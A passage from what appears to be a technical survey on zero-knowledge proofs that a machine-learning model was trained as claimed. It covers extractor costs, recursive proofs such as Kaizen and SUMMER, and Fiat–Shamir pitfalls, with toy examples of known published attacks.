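Although nobody runs the extractor, its running time affects how much a security proof guarantees. Take the lender that gets two contradictory claims accepted about one commitment. The proof that this can't happen combines the lender with the extractor to make an algorithm that finds two openings. If the lender does 2^80 steps of work and the extractor runs it 2^46 times, the combined algorithm does 2^126 steps. An attacker who makes t steps can break a typical commitment, based on 256-bit hashes or a group of about 2^256 elements, with probability about t²/2^256. For t = 2^126, this is

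2^252 / 2^256 = 2^-4

The theorem then guarantees only that the lender succeeds with probability at most 1/16. If the proof needs two extractions of this length, one for each claim, t doubles and the bound rises to 1/4. The proof no longer gives the regulator a reason to believe that a cheating lender will fail, although nobody knows how to exploit this. For a lender that succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, the extractor needs about 2^10 times as many runs, and the calculated bound exceeds 1.

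The table applies the same formula to one extraction of 2^23 weights from a lender that does 2^80 steps and always succeeds.

| How the extractor gets the weights | Runs of the prover | Bound on breaking the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with four challenges per round | 2^46 | 2^-4 |
| Tree with three challenges per round | about 2^36 | 2^-23 |
| Solving for polynomial coefficients | 2^23 | 2^-50 |
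| Hash queries, exponents or decryption | 1 | 2^-96 |

A designer can compensate for a slow extractor with longer hashes or larger groups. To get back from 2^-4 to 2^-96, the exponent has to rise from 256 to 348.

The figures for rewinding are still too favourable because these extractors have a bound only on their *expected* running time, and the formula t²/2^256 fails for such algorithms. For example, an algorithm that usually does nothing but works for 2^128 steps with probability 2^-48 has an expected running time of 2^80. It breaks the commitment with probability of about 2^-48, whereas the formula would give 2^-96. With an expected time of 2^126, the same strategy succeeds about one time in four.

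An extractor that needs only one run cannot make up for a larger error elsewhere in the protocol. Garg and colleagues give a formula in which cheating in their n simulated computers escapes inspection with probability 2^(-n/8). With 512 computers, this is 2^-64 per attempt, so a commitment bound of 2^-96 would add little to their system's security.

These losses are a reason to look for straight-line extraction in protocols designed for rewinding. Methods for doing this in three-message protocols such as Schnorr's have existed since 2003. In one of them, the prover computes answers to two challenges for the same first message, hashes each answer separately, and reveals only the one that a further hash selects. In the toy example, it would hash the answer 4 to the challenge 3 and the answer 6 to the challenge 8. The extractor reads both answers from the prover's hash queries and computes the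 secret 7 from a single run. A prover that knows only one of the answers passes half the time, so the proof repeats the procedure, for example 128 times.

In 2024, Rotem and Tessaro published the first such methods for protocols with many rounds, including those that fold vectors in half. One method gives shorter proofs but applies to fewer protocols, and the other is also proven secure against provers with quantum computers. The counting argument still applies to both. If the extractor recovers the data only from the proof and the hash queries, the prover has to hash the whole dataset in some form, even though it sends the verifier only a small part of the result.

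## Extraction across thousands of training steps

Each step of a training run starts from the weights the previous step produced. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists this dependence among the reasons why training is much harder to prove than inference. A prover that covers a whole run in one proof has to wait until training ends and then process all the steps together, including all the intermediate weights.

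The lender could prove each step separately. A proof of one step can be smaller than 20 kB, but 10,000 of them may still come to 200 MB. The regulator would have to check them all, and also that each step starts from the weights committed to in the previous step. If the proofs are recursive, each one also proves that the one before it is valid, so the regulator checks only the last. Paul Valiant introduced this idea in 2008 as *incrementally verifiable computation*, or IVC.

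### A proof that checks the previous proof

Proof systems usually work on a circuit, which is a computation written out as additions and multiplications modulo a prime. After step t, the public statement is

x_t = (c_D, c_s, t, c_t)

where c_D is the commitment to the dataset, c_s the commitment to the seed and c_t the commitment to the current weights. The circuit for step t takes the batch, the old and new weights, the previous commitment c_{t−1} and the previous proof π_{t−1} as secret inputs. It makes three checks:

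1. The batch consists of the examples in c_D that the seed assigns to step t.
2. One gradient update on this batch turns the weights in c_{t−1} into the weights in c_t.
3. The verification algorithm accepts π_{t−1} for the statement (c_D, c_s, t − 1, c_{t−1}).

The first step has no earlier proof, so its circuit checks that the starting weights come from the seed. If the optimiser keeps running averages, as Adam does, c_t has to commit to those as well.

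Recursion requires knowledge soundness even if one only wants to rule out false statements. Short proofs are sound only against efficient provers, so proofs of false statements that the verifier would accept usually exist, although nobody can find them. The claim "a valid proof of the first t − 1 steps exists" can therefore be true even if one of those steps was wrong. To conclude anything about the earlier steps, we must be able to extract the earlier proof π_{t−1} from the prover.

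### How Kaizen proves one update

Kaizen, a system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, proves each gradient update with a method based on the *sumcheck protocol*, which reduces a claim about a large sum to a claim about one value of a polynomial. For example, a prover working modulo 11 has four secret numbers, 4, 7, 2 and 5, which are the values of f(x, y) = 4 − 2x + 3y at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The prover claims that they add up to 18, which is 7 modulo 11.

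The prover first sends the sum over y as a polynomial in x, p(X) = 7X. The verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) = 0 + 7 = 7, picks a random number, say 3, and computes p(3) = 21 ≡ 10. The prover then sends q(Y) = f(3, Y) = 9 + 3Y. The verifier checks that q(0) + q(1) = 9 + 12 = 21 ≡ 10, picks another random number, say 5, and computes q(5) = 24 ≡ 2. The verifier then only has to check that f(3, 5) = 2, which it can do using a polynomial commitment to f. A table of 10 million weights needs 24 variables, so a sum over all of it takes 24 rounds.

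A neural network computes many sums, because each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products. A claim about a matrix product therefore reduces to one claim about each of the two matrices, at random points. In the GKR approach, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, the verifier applies this reduction layer by layer, working backwards through the computation until only claims about the committed values remain. Here, those values are the batch and the weights before and after the update.

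Sumcheck is not zero-knowledge by itself, as the survey *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) points out. In the example, p(0) and p(1) are the sums 4 + 7 and 2 + 5 modulo 11, so they reveal something about the secret numbers. A private proof must mask such messages with random values.

### Postponing the expensive check

Checking the claims about polynomial commitments inside the circuit at every step would take a lot of computation. Kaizen uses commitments that allow *aggregation*, which merges many claims into one. Suppose the prover has committed to polynomials f_1 and f_2 and claims that they have the values 2 and 6 at the same point z. (An extra sumcheck can bring claims about different points to a common one.) The verifier picks a random ρ and replaces the two claims with the single claim that f_1 + ρ · f_2 has the value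 2 + 6ρ at z.

For ρ = 3, the claimed value is 20, or 9 modulo 11. If f_2(z) is actually 5, the true value is 2 + 15 = 17, or 6 modulo 11, so the merged claim is false too. If at least one of the original claims is false, at most one choice of ρ makes the merged claim true. With Pedersen commitments, anyone can compute the commitment to f_1 + ρ · f_2 from the commitments to f_1 and f_2, without knowing the polynomials.

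A recursive prover can merge the claims from each new step into one outstanding claim. It passes this claim on with the commitments and the step counter, and settles it in the final proof. The lender doesn't have to decide beforehand how long to train, because after any iteration it has a commitment to the current weights and a proof for the run so far, and can continue from there.

Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested Kaizen on VGG-11, an image network with 10 million weights, using batches of 16 images. Each iteration took 15 minutes to prove. The 1.63 MB proof took 130 milliseconds to check, however many iterations it covered. They calculate that a general-purpose recursive proof would take 24 times as long, about six hours per iteration, and have 27 times the memory overhead.

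Even so, proving a whole run is slow. With batches of 16, one pass over 50,000 images takes 3,125 iterations, which take about 33 days to prove. Proving 10,000 iterations takes about 104 days.

### Peeling off one step at a time

To show that the lender knows the data and weights behind a recursive proof, the extractor starts with the last training step, T. The lender's program P_T outputs the last statement and the proof π_T. The extractor uses this program to recover the witness for step T, which consists of the last batch, the weights before and after the update, and the proof π_{T−1}.

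A second program, P_{T−1}, runs P_T and the extractor and outputs only π_{T−1}. This program is a prover for the first T − 1 steps, and its proof is valid because the last circuit checked it. The extractor can therefore recover π_{T−2} from P_{T−1}, which gives a program P_{T−2}, and so on down to the first step. As in ZkAudit, the binding property ensures that each step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

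Each program contains the extractor for the step above it, so the slowdowns multiply. If an extractor takes twice as long as the prover it works on, P_{T−1} takes twice as long as P_T, P_{T−2} takes four times as long, and so on. For 10,000 steps, the factor is 2^10,000, a number with 3,011 digits.

Aggregation can cause such a doubling. To separate f_1 and f_2, an extractor that rewinds needs f_1 + ρ · f_2 for two different values of ρ. If f_1 is itself a combination from earlier steps, the extractor must obtain f_1 twice to separate it, which takes four runs in all. The number of runs doubles again with every earlier step.

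An extractor this slow is useless in a security proof, since a known attack already breaks a typical commitment in about 2^128 steps.

A factor of two per layer is also optimistic for long witnesses. The extractor described earlier, which solves for 2^23 polynomial coefficients, needs about 2^23 runs of the prover for a single proof. Five layers would need about 2^115 runs, and six would need about 2^138, which is more work than the known attack requires.

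### The same dataset in every step

The circuit's third check uses the same c_D for the previous proof and the current step. If the circuit allowed the previous proof to refer to any dataset, the extractor would return a list of datasets D_1, D_2, …, D_T, one for each step.

The model with a single weight w has gradient w − y for a borrower who repays y. Suppose w starts at 0 and the learning rate is 1/2. A first step on a borrower with y = 2 gives w = 1. If the next borrower comes from the lender's own records and has y = 4, the second step gives w = 2.5. If the next borrower comes from the purchased file and has y = 10, it gives w = 5.5. Both updates are correct gradient steps, so a circuit that doesn't compare datasets accepts either. The lender could therefore train on the purchased file for 9,999 steps and on its own records for the last one. An auditor checking the final c_D would find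 no column for ethnicity, but would have checked only one batch out of 10,000.

If every step uses the same c_D, binding forces every batch to come from the same committed dataset. But if each step opens only its own batch, the extractor may not recover the whole dataset. A run of 10,000 steps with 16 records each uses at most 160,000 records. If the dataset has 262,144, at least 102,144 of them never enter a batch. These records didn't influence the weights, so the claim about training doesn't depend on them. If the relation requires the full D, the lender has to prove separately, once, that it knows an opening of c_D.

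The chain also needs a fixed starting point. When the lender fine-tunes an existing model, the starting weights don't come from a seed, so the statement has to identify them another way. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* makes digests of the starting weights, the final weights and the dataset public, so a verifier can compare the digest of the starting weights with that of a known model.

### Chains and trees

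Training steps must run in sequence, but their proofs can be combined in a binary tree. One proof can show that c_0 leads to c_1 in one step, and another that c_1 leads to c_2. A parent proof verifies both, checks that they share the commitment c_1 and the dataset commitment c_D, and thereby shows that c_0 leads to c_2 in two steps. Pairs of parent proofs combine in the same way. For 10,000 steps, the tree has 14 levels of parent proofs, since 2^13 = 8,192 < 10,000 < 2^14 = 16,384.

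If each level doubles the running time, extracting one training step now takes 2^14 times as long as running the lender's prover, instead of up to 2^10,000 times as long. Extracting all the training steps one after another takes at most about 2^28 times as long. For a lender that does 2^80 computational steps, the combined algorithm takes 2^108, and the formula t²/2^256 from the previous section gives a bound of 2^-40.

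The lender can build the tree as it trains, merging two proofs whenever they cover equally many steps. After 10,000 steps, it has five finished trees, covering 8,192, 1,024, 512, 256 and 16 steps, which it merges at the end. Abbaszadeh and colleagues added measurements of a tree-based recursion strategy to the July 2024 revision of their paper. This strategy can reduce the loss in extraction from exponential to manageable, but only if the extractor for a single level is fast enough.

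A general-purpose extractor may not be. Chiesa, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Security Bounds for Proof-Carrying Data from Straightline Extractors*, examined the standard analyses of recursive proofs. Proof-carrying data extends IVC to computations that branch and involve several parties. The standard construction, by Bitansky and colleagues in 2013, starts from any short proof with an extractor whose size is polynomial in the prover's size. If a prover of size n has an extractor of size n^c, then after d levels the size is about

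n^(c^d)

This is polynomial in n only if d doesn't grow with the security parameter. Most later analyses have the same restriction, including that of Nova, a 2022 system that merges the checks for successive steps instead of verifying a full proof each time.

The table shows how much computation extraction takes for different arrangements of 10,000 steps, assuming either that each level doubles the extractor's running time or that each level squares its size.

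| Arrangement | Levels | Factor if time doubles | Size if it squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 10,000 | 2^10,000 | n^(2^10,000) |
| Binary tree | 14 | 2^14 | n^16,384 |
| Tree with 100 branches per node | 2 | 2^2 | n^4 |

Valiant's construction used a tree and an extractor whose running time is proportional to the prover's, as in the doubling column. If the running time squares at each level, a binary tree is still too deep. Bitansky and colleagues handled long computations with wide trees, whose depth stays constant even as the number of steps grows polynomially. But two levels of squaring still give n^4, which is 2^160 for a prover of size 2^40. A wide tree can also make each level slower to extract. If a node merges 100 claims with random multipliers, a rewinding extractor needs 100 independent mixtures to separate them, so two levels take 10,000 runs, compared with four in a binary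 tree.

A constant-depth theorem technically applies to a run of 10,000 steps, because 10,000 is a constant, but it doesn't give the regulator a usable number. Chiesa and colleagues note that even the exponent c is unknown when the extractor is only assumed to exist. Practitioners nevertheless choose parameters that make a single proof secure and assume that the recursive system is equally secure, an assumption that the standard analyses don't justify.

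### A circuit can't contain a random oracle

Straight-line extraction should remove the problem, because it runs the prover only once. The extractor reads the last witness from the prover's hash queries, finds π_{T−1} in it, and searches the same list for the queries used to produce π_{T−1}. Extracting 10,000 layers then takes 10,000 searches of one list, so the work does not multiply from layer to layer.

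However, the extractor works only if every layer uses the same random oracle, which the circuit can't compute. To verify π_{t−1}, the circuit has to recompute hashes, including the challenges, which a non-interactive proof usually derives by hashing the transcript so far. A real hash function such as SHA-256 can be written as a circuit, but a random oracle can't, because it is a table of random answers with 2^256 rows for 256-bit inputs.

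Designers therefore build a real hash function into the circuit. The security proof for a single layer treats the hash as an oracle, but the recursive system works only if the hash is an ordinary program. A prover can run that program without querying an oracle, so the extractor has no list of queries to read. One must then assume that another extractor exists for the system with the real hash, which brings back the growth with depth.

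Valiant's 2008 security proof treated the same hash function sometimes as a random oracle and sometimes as a short circuit. He noted that this was nonstandard and conjectured that the usual random oracle model would not be enough. Cryptographers later proved the conjecture for zero-knowledge systems that can read a long witness piece by piece. A zero-knowledge proof of training is normally such a system, since the data arrives in batches and has to stay secret.

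Another impossibility result rules out succinct arguments about computations that query the random oracle, even if the arguments are interactive and only need to be secure against efficient provers. This blocks the most direct way to do recursion in the random oracle model. To see roughly why such arguments fail, suppose a prover claims to know the sum of the oracle's answers to the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000. A verifier that queries the oracle for 1,000 of these answers will miss a single false one 99.9% of the time. If the answers came from an ordinary function, a proof could use the function's formula to cover them all at once, but the oracle's answers are random and have no formula.

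Other IVC constructions rely on standard assumptions and use no oracle, but they are generally designed only for ordinary soundness, which is not enough for the lender's claim.

### Oracles that a circuit can check

Giving the oracle more structure is one way around the difficulty. In the *signed random oracle model*, which Chiesa and Tromer used in 2010, the oracle signs each query and its answer. The circuit then checks a signature, which is an ordinary computation, instead of evaluating the oracle. A real system would need a trusted device or service to do the signing. In the *arithmetised random oracle model*, everyone can also query a polynomial related to the oracle, so that a proof can check many answers together.

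Chiesa and colleagues proved that recursion costs essentially no security in such models if the underlying proof has a straight-line extractor. Let q be the number of oracle queries the prover may make and N the number of proofs that the recursion verifies. The knowledge error then satisfies

κ_recursive(q, N) ≤ κ_single(q)

Earlier bounds had the form N · κ_single(q). For N = 10,000 steps, this reduces security by about 13 bits, so an error of 2^-100 becomes about 2^-87. That loss is small compared with a factor of 2^10,000, but choosing the parameters requires knowing N in advance. The new bound doesn't depend on N, so a lender can choose the parameters before deciding how long to train.

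The factor N would normally come from guessing which of the N proofs defeats the extractor. Straight-line extraction makes the guess unnecessary, because one can run the cheating prover once, extract from its proofs layer by layer, and stop at the first proof where extraction fails. That proof is a successful attack on the single-proof system.

Deployed systems use ordinary hash functions, not signed or arithmetised oracles. Chiesa and colleagues propose an idealised version of these systems in which the prover attaches a list of all the oracle queries and answers that the circuit relies on. The circuit assumes the answers are correct, and the verifier checks them by querying the oracle. The list makes the proof too long for practical use, but their theorem applies to this version. They conjecture that attacks on the real system are no more effective than attacks on the idealised one. In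 their slides, they present this as a way to justify the common assumption that a recursive proof is as secure as the proofs it is made from.

This argument is heuristic, but cryptographers already accept a similar one when they treat a real hash function as a random oracle. It would support a long training run in Kaizen if the proof of each iteration had a straight-line extractor in an oracle model. It doesn't cover systems whose extractor comes from an assumption about the prover's program. Chiesa and colleagues say that finding useful bounds for those systems is still an open problem.

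*IVC in the Open-and-sign Random Oracle Model* (2025) proposes another modified oracle to reduce the same two theoretical problems, the growth in extraction time and the need for circuits to enforce conditions on oracle calls. It also notes the practical problem that proofs often come in a form that is awkward for the circuits checking them.

### SUMMER and its Merkle trees

*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) applies recursive proofs to recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running internal state. The network uses the same weights at every position, so the gradient must account for their effect across the whole sequence. *SUMMER* uses sumcheck to prove this gradient calculation, which is done with rounded numbers.

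Functions such as tanh don't reduce to a few additions and multiplications. SUMMER handles them with a *lookup argument*, which shows that each pair of input and output appears in an agreed table. After the proof system has encoded the pairs as numbers, the method Li and Fan use, called LogUp, checks an equation of the form

Σ 1/(X − a_i) = Σ m_j/(X − t_j)

at a random X. The a_i are the pairs from the computation, the t_j are the table's entries, and m_j is the number of times the computation uses entry t_j. A pair that isn't in the table adds a term on the left that nothing on the right can match.

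SUMMER took 70.1 seconds to prove an iteration on a network with 12 million weights that predicts text one character at a time. Li and Fan report that it was 8.5 times faster than an IVC baseline and used 11.6 times less memory. The table includes the first version of Kaizen, from February 2024. The total times assume that every iteration takes equally long.

| System | Weights | One iteration | 10,000 iterations | Proof size | Verification |
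|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen, February 2024 (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | 10 million | 22 minutes | 153 days | 1.36 MB | 103 ms |
| Kaizen, July 2024 (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | 10 million | 15 minutes | 104 days | 1.63 MB | 130 ms |
| SUMMER (Li and Fan) | 12 million | 70.1 seconds | 8 days | 165 kB | 20 ms |

The networks require different amounts of computation per weight, so the difference between Kaizen and SUMMER reflects the networks as well as the proof systems. An image network applies the same few weights at many positions in a picture, and the proof has to cover all of those operations.

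SUMMER combines the commitments and proofs from the individual steps using Merkle trees and ends with one commitment and one short proof. A Merkle root alone would commit the lender to 10,000 proofs without showing that they are valid. Spot checks would probably miss a single false step, which is enough to replace honestly trained weights with purchased ones. The final proof therefore has to show that every step is valid, which is why the recursive composition of the sumcheck and lookup proofs matters so much to Li and Fan's claim that the committed model came from the committed dataset.

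A security proof for one iteration of SUMMER doesn't establish that claim for a full run unless the individual step proofs can be extracted from the final one. A Merkle tree helps in the random oracle model, because the extractor can follow the hash queries from the root down to each step. But if the circuit also checks those hashes, it contains a real hash function, and the argument then depends on either one of the modified oracles or the conjecture of Chiesa and colleagues.

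## When the verifier's challenges come from a hash function

An interactive proof convinces only the verifier who chose the challenges. If the regulator shows a court its conversation with the lender, the court can't rule out that the two made it up. Anyone who picks the challenge first can write an accepted conversation, such as (12, 3, 9) in Schnorr's protocol. Every court, customer and foreign regulator would therefore need its own conversation with the lender, and the lender would have to keep its prover running for as long as anyone might ask.

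In 1986, Fiat and Shamir found a way for the prover to do without the verifier. In the *Fiat–Shamir transform*, the prover computes each challenge itself by hashing the statement x together with all its messages so far:

e_1 = H(x, a_1), e_2 = H(x, a_1, a_2), and so on

In the toy version of Schnorr's protocol, the statement is h = 13 and the first message is t = 9. If H(13, 9) = 3, the prover answers z = 4 and publishes (9, 4). Even years later, anyone can recompute the 3 and check that 2^4 and 9 · 13^3 are equal modulo 23 without contacting the prover. The transform requires a verifier that sends only random numbers. The protocol of Melissaris and colleagues doesn't qualify because its verifier relies on a secret number Δ.

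When the challenges come from a hash function, a dishonest prover can retry in private. A lender who doesn't know the secret can pick the challenge 3, work backwards to a first message t that fits it, compute H(h, t), and try again if the result isn't 3. With eleven possible challenges, this takes about eleven attempts. With 2^256 possible challenges it is hopeless, but every security bound now depends on how many hashes the attacker can compute.

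### What the random oracle model guarantees

Pointcheval and Stern proved in 1996 that the transform is sound if H is a random oracle. Extraction still works because the extractor can simulate the oracle. When the prover hashes (13, 9), the extractor returns 3 on one run and 8 on another, then computes the secret from the prover's two responses as before.

A prover may hash Q different first messages and then use the oracle's answers to choose which one to complete. After a reset it will probably complete a different one, and the extractor can't combine answers to different first messages. The extractor therefore needs about Q attempts for each further answer. In a protocol with μ rounds of challenges, a naive extractor loses a factor of Q in every round. In general, the attacker's chance of success can also grow by a factor of about Q^μ.

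Attema, Fehr and Klooß (2023), in *Fiat-Shamir Transformation of Multi-Round Interactive Proofs (Extended Version)*, proved that this doesn't happen to protocols whose extractor needs a fixed number of answers in each round. If the interactive protocol has knowledge error κ, the transformed one has knowledge error at most

(Q + 1) · κ

however many rounds there are. Their extractor saves time by giving up early. A single run of the prover shows whether a branch of the tree of answers can be of use, and the extractor builds the rest of the branch only if it can.

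The protocol that repeatedly halves a vector of 2^23 weights over 23 rounds, with challenges from a set of 2^256, has an interactive knowledge error of at most 46/2^256, or about 2^-250. Against a lender who computes 2^80 hashes, the new bound is about 2^-170. The general bound multiplies 2^-250 by 2^1840, so it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

The extractor's running time is less reassuring. If K is the number of answers in the full tree, the extractor runs the prover K + Q · (K − 1) times on average. With three challenges per round, K is 3^23, or about 2^36, so for a lender who computes 2^80 hashes, the extractor needs about 2^116 runs of at least 2^80 steps each. The total, at least about 2^196 steps, is far more than the 2^128 it takes to compute a discrete logarithm in such a group directly. The theorem still bounds the knowledge error, but it no longer shows that this lender can't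 open its commitment in two ways. Straight-line extractors avoid these repeated runs.

Running several copies in parallel works well interactively but can fail badly after the transform. Five copies of the halving protocol with only 2^31 possible challenges have an interactive error of about 2^-127. A cheating prover can prepare each copy for two challenges per round, so one copy gets a suitable challenge with probability 2^-30. The prover varies its first message until the hash gives the first copy a suitable challenge, then does the same for the second copy in the next round, and so on. After five rounds and about 5 · 2^30 (roughly five billion) hashes, all five copies pass. Attema and colleagues analysed this kind of attack for protocols with at least as many copies as rounds, and found that its success probability grows with Q^μ. A designer can avoid the attack by drawing challenges from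 a much larger set, so that one copy suffices.

Later work covers more of the proof systems that training proofs use. Attema, Fehr and colleagues (2026), in *The Fiat—Shamir Transformation of (Γ1, . . . , Γμ)-Special-Sound Interactive Proofs*, extended the bound (Q + 1) · κ to protocols in which extraction depends on which answers the extractor has, as well as how many. For example, a protocol may merge 100 claims using independent random multipliers modulo a prime near 2^128. In the worst case, 2^12,672 answers aren't enough to separate the claims, because they may all be combinations of the same 99 answers. But 100 linearly independent answers are always enough, and the new theorem counts only those. The theorem also covers proofs that open random entries of a Merkle tree. Chiesa, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fiat–Shamir Security of Succinct Arguments from Functional Commitments*,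 studied a popular construction that combines an idealised proof with a commitment to functions such as polynomials. They proved that the resulting protocols have *state-restoration security*, meaning that they withstand a prover who may return the verifier to earlier points and ask for new challenges. Hashing gives a prover this same freedom, so the Fiat–Shamir transform is secure for these protocols in the random oracle model.

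### Leaving the statement out of the hash

All these theorems assume that the prover hashes the whole statement. Programmers have often left part of it out, a mistake known as *weak* Fiat–Shamir. Dao, Miller and colleagues (2023) found this mistake in 36 open-source implementations across 12 proof systems. They surveyed more than 75 implementations, according to their later slides, *Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems* (2024). They also worked out attacks on four systems, including Bulletproofs, which halves vectors as described earlier, and Spartan, which uses sumcheck. In one private blockchain protocol, the mistake could have let an attacker create unlimited currency.

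The attack on Schnorr's proof takes one line. Suppose the challenge is H(t) instead of H(h, t). The prover picks t = 18 without knowing its exponent, and the hash gives e = 3. It picks z = 10 and solves the verification equation for h:

h = (2^10 / 18)^(1/3) = 9 (mod 23)

The check succeeds because 2^10 and 18 · 9^3 both leave a remainder of 12, even though the prover never knew an exponent for h. The trick would have failed if someone else had fixed h in advance, so the fault matters when the prover can choose the statement along with the proof.

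A lender normally can, because it makes c_w itself and often c_D too. Dao and colleagues show what this means for Plonk, a widely used proof system for circuits. If the public values aren't in the hash, the verifier's check leaves the attacker one linear equation in them, whose coefficients depend on the challenge. The attacker can choose all the values but one and solve for the last. For instance, the equation might be

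3 · c_D + 5 · c_w ≡ 10 (mod 11)

A lender who wants to pass off a purchased network sets c_w = 6, an honest commitment to the purchased weights, and gets c_D = 8. With numbers of realistic size, c_D looks like any other hash value, but nobody can open it, so it does not usefully commit the lender to any dataset. The lender can still open c_w and prove that its predictions come from the purchased network.

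If the credit bureau has already published c_D, the lender has to solve for a different value. Solving for c_w would leave it with a commitment to weights it can't open, which would be a problem if a customer asked for a proof of inference. But the statement may contain other public values that nobody examines closely, such as a digest of the settings or of a log file, and the lender can solve for any of these instead.

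The remedy is to hash everything the verifier sees before deriving the first challenge: c_D, c_w, the commitment to the seed, the number of steps, the description of the algorithm and the system's parameters. In a recursive proof, this applies at every layer, to the commitments between steps as well as the final ones. Dao and colleagues wrote Decree, a tool to help programmers avoid omissions. Orrù's *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (2026) drafts a common specification in which a single object absorbs each message in turn and then outputs the challenges.

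Mistakes of this kind persist. Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov, in *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs*, found a deployed verifier that computed its last challenge wrongly. That challenge merges several claims about polynomials into one, as ρ does in Kaizen's aggregation. If the true values are 2 and 6, a prover who knows in advance that ρ = 3 can claim 5 and 5 instead. Both claims are false, but the merged claim is true because 5 + 3·5 = 2 + 3·6.

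### Circuits that can compute the hash

Even a flawless implementation uses an ordinary hash function such as SHA-256 where the theorems assume a random oracle. Cryptographers have known for decades that this substitution can fail, but their counterexamples were mostly protocols designed to fail. In 2025, *How to Prove False Statements*, by Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, showed that for any hash function used in a standard proof system built on GKR, there are circuits for which a dishonest prover can get a false statement accepted.

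These circuits compute the Fiat–Shamir hash function internally. In *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, Arnon and Yogev (2025) explain why the theorems don't cover them. A proof in the random oracle model fixes the interactive protocol before introducing the oracle, so neither the protocol nor the circuit can depend on the oracle's answers. Once a short program replaces the oracle, a circuit can contain that program, so security in the idealised model doesn't carry over to every circuit. The interactive protocol remains sound, and the failure doesn't depend on a weakness in SHA-256.

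Khovratovich and colleagues also showed that for any circuit, there is another circuit that gives the same output on every input, but for which the prover can "prove" a wrong output. So whether a proof is trustworthy can depend on how the circuit is written, even if it performs the approved computation.

Several training proofs belong to the same family, including Kaizen and zkDL (Sun et al.). The 2025 result doesn't include a forged proof for either system, and nobody else has published one. As described, zkDL's verifier chooses the random numbers, so the attack doesn't apply to that version.

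Opinions differ on how much to worry. The blog post *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* describes the result as exciting theory but expects no practical attacks, because the situations are still "highly contrived". *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) is more pessimistic about ideal models in general, which it says can make cryptographers "confident in schemes that are totally insecure in the real world". The optimistic view seems right about attacks known so far, but it is less comforting for a proof of training, because a successful attack might be hard to recognise. Almost every statement about short commitments is true, so the forged statement would probably be true as well. Its only flaw would be that no extractor could get a dataset out of the lender.

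### Proposed repairs

Khovratovich and colleagues suggested allowing only circuits too simple to compute the hash, or equivalently, using a hash too complex for the circuits. Arnon and Yogev consider this highly impractical because designers make hash functions small and fast, while proof systems are meant to handle large computations. They also doubt that it would provide any real security.

One proposal makes the challenge hard to compute but easy to check. The prover hashes the statement and its first message to get a puzzle, solves the puzzle, and then hashes the solution along with everything else to get the challenge. The verifier receives the solution and only has to check it. A circuit that computes the challenge would have to solve the puzzle itself, so solving it must take more work than the whole circuit does. The puzzle must also resist lucky guesses. Bitcoin's puzzle is unsuitable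 because a single guess has a small but real probability of solving it.

For training, the puzzles would be large. One gradient step on zkDL's network of 10 million weights, with a batch of 64, takes about two billion multiplications (640 million for the predictions and roughly twice that for the gradients). A puzzle of more than two billion operations would occupy a processor core for about a second, and Sun and colleagues report proving such a step in less than a second. If one proof covered 10,000 steps, the puzzle would need more than 20 trillion operations, or hours of work on one core.

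Arnon and Yogev proved their version secure in a model where circuits may contain gates that query the random oracle. The known attacks on the ordinary transform succeed in the same model. Their proof covers only three-message protocols, and they left longer ones such as GKR for future work. They also warn that a real hash function might have weaknesses the model doesn't capture.

Other researchers have proved the transform secure for particular protocols without an oracle, using special hash functions based on standard assumptions, but most of these are too slow for practical use. Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, found negative results of the same kind for R1CS, a common way of writing a circuit as a list of equations. Fenzi also presented a modified protocol and reduced its soundness to that of the original protocol.

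A regulator that only needs to convince itself can avoid the question by sending its own challenges. To convince a wider public, the lender could timestamp each message and then take the next challenge from a public source of random bits. With new bits every 30 seconds, 23 rounds would take about 12 minutes. Using a public source also stops the lender from retrying in private, but everyone has to trust the source and the timestamps.

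### Fixed circuits and circuits the prover chooses

When the prover and the verifier fix the training procedure beforehand, as in zkDL, the circuit consists of matrix products, comparisons with zero and weight updates, and the lender controls only the data and the seed. The 2025 attack needs a circuit designed for it, so it doesn't apply here. That is a good reason to think a fixed public training circuit is less exposed, but no theorem establishes that GKR with SHA-256 is sound even for matrix products.

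Real training circuits may also contain hashing. If c_D is a Merkle root, the circuit hashes each batch to compare it with c_D, but the designer can use a different hash function there from the one that produces the challenges. A recursive circuit has to compute the challenge hash, so forbidding circuits that compute it would rule out this kind of recursion. The 2023 theorem that recursion loses essentially no security doesn't establish that this recursion is secure, because it assumes a single proof that has an extractor even for circuits that query the oracle, and the ordinary transform is open to attack in such a model. However, the designers wrote and published the recursive circuit, and no known attack works by choosing only the circuit's inputs.

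After approving a training algorithm in ordinary code, the regulator should generate the circuit from that code itself or get it from someone other than the lender. If the lender supplies an optimised circuit, the regulator could test it on a million inputs, find every output correct, and still have accepted one of the dangerous equivalents.

A lender gains little from being allowed to choose the architecture from a menu. The number of layers, their widths and the learning rate take perhaps a hundred bits to specify, and a public compiler turns them into matrix products, which leaves the lender nowhere to put a hash function.

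The argument fails when the lender writes the training program and keeps it secret. The lender can then design the circuit knowing the hash function, which is when the attack works. Committing to the program first doesn't help, because the hash function is already public. The limit on program length that Liu and Sharma use to keep weights out of the code doesn't help either, since SHA-256 fits into a few kilobytes. Some proof systems use one fixed, public circuit that runs any program, much as a processor does. The program is an input to that circuit, so a lender who chooses the program has the same freedom as one who chooses the circuit.

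## Later proofs about the same weights, and protection against altered proofs

After proving how a model was trained, a lender usually has to prove more about it. Suppose that in March the lender publishes the commitments c_D and c_w, with a proof that the approved algorithm turns the dataset in c_D into the weights in c_w. In June it proves to a rejected applicant that these weights produced her score. In September it proves to the regulator that the model approves men and women at rates within five percentage points of each other. In December it deletes a former customer's record and proves that a new commitment contains the old dataset without that record. A mortgage company has also licensed the weights and trained them further on its own loans. It publishes a commitment c_v to the new weights, with a proof that they are a fine-tuned version of those in c_w.

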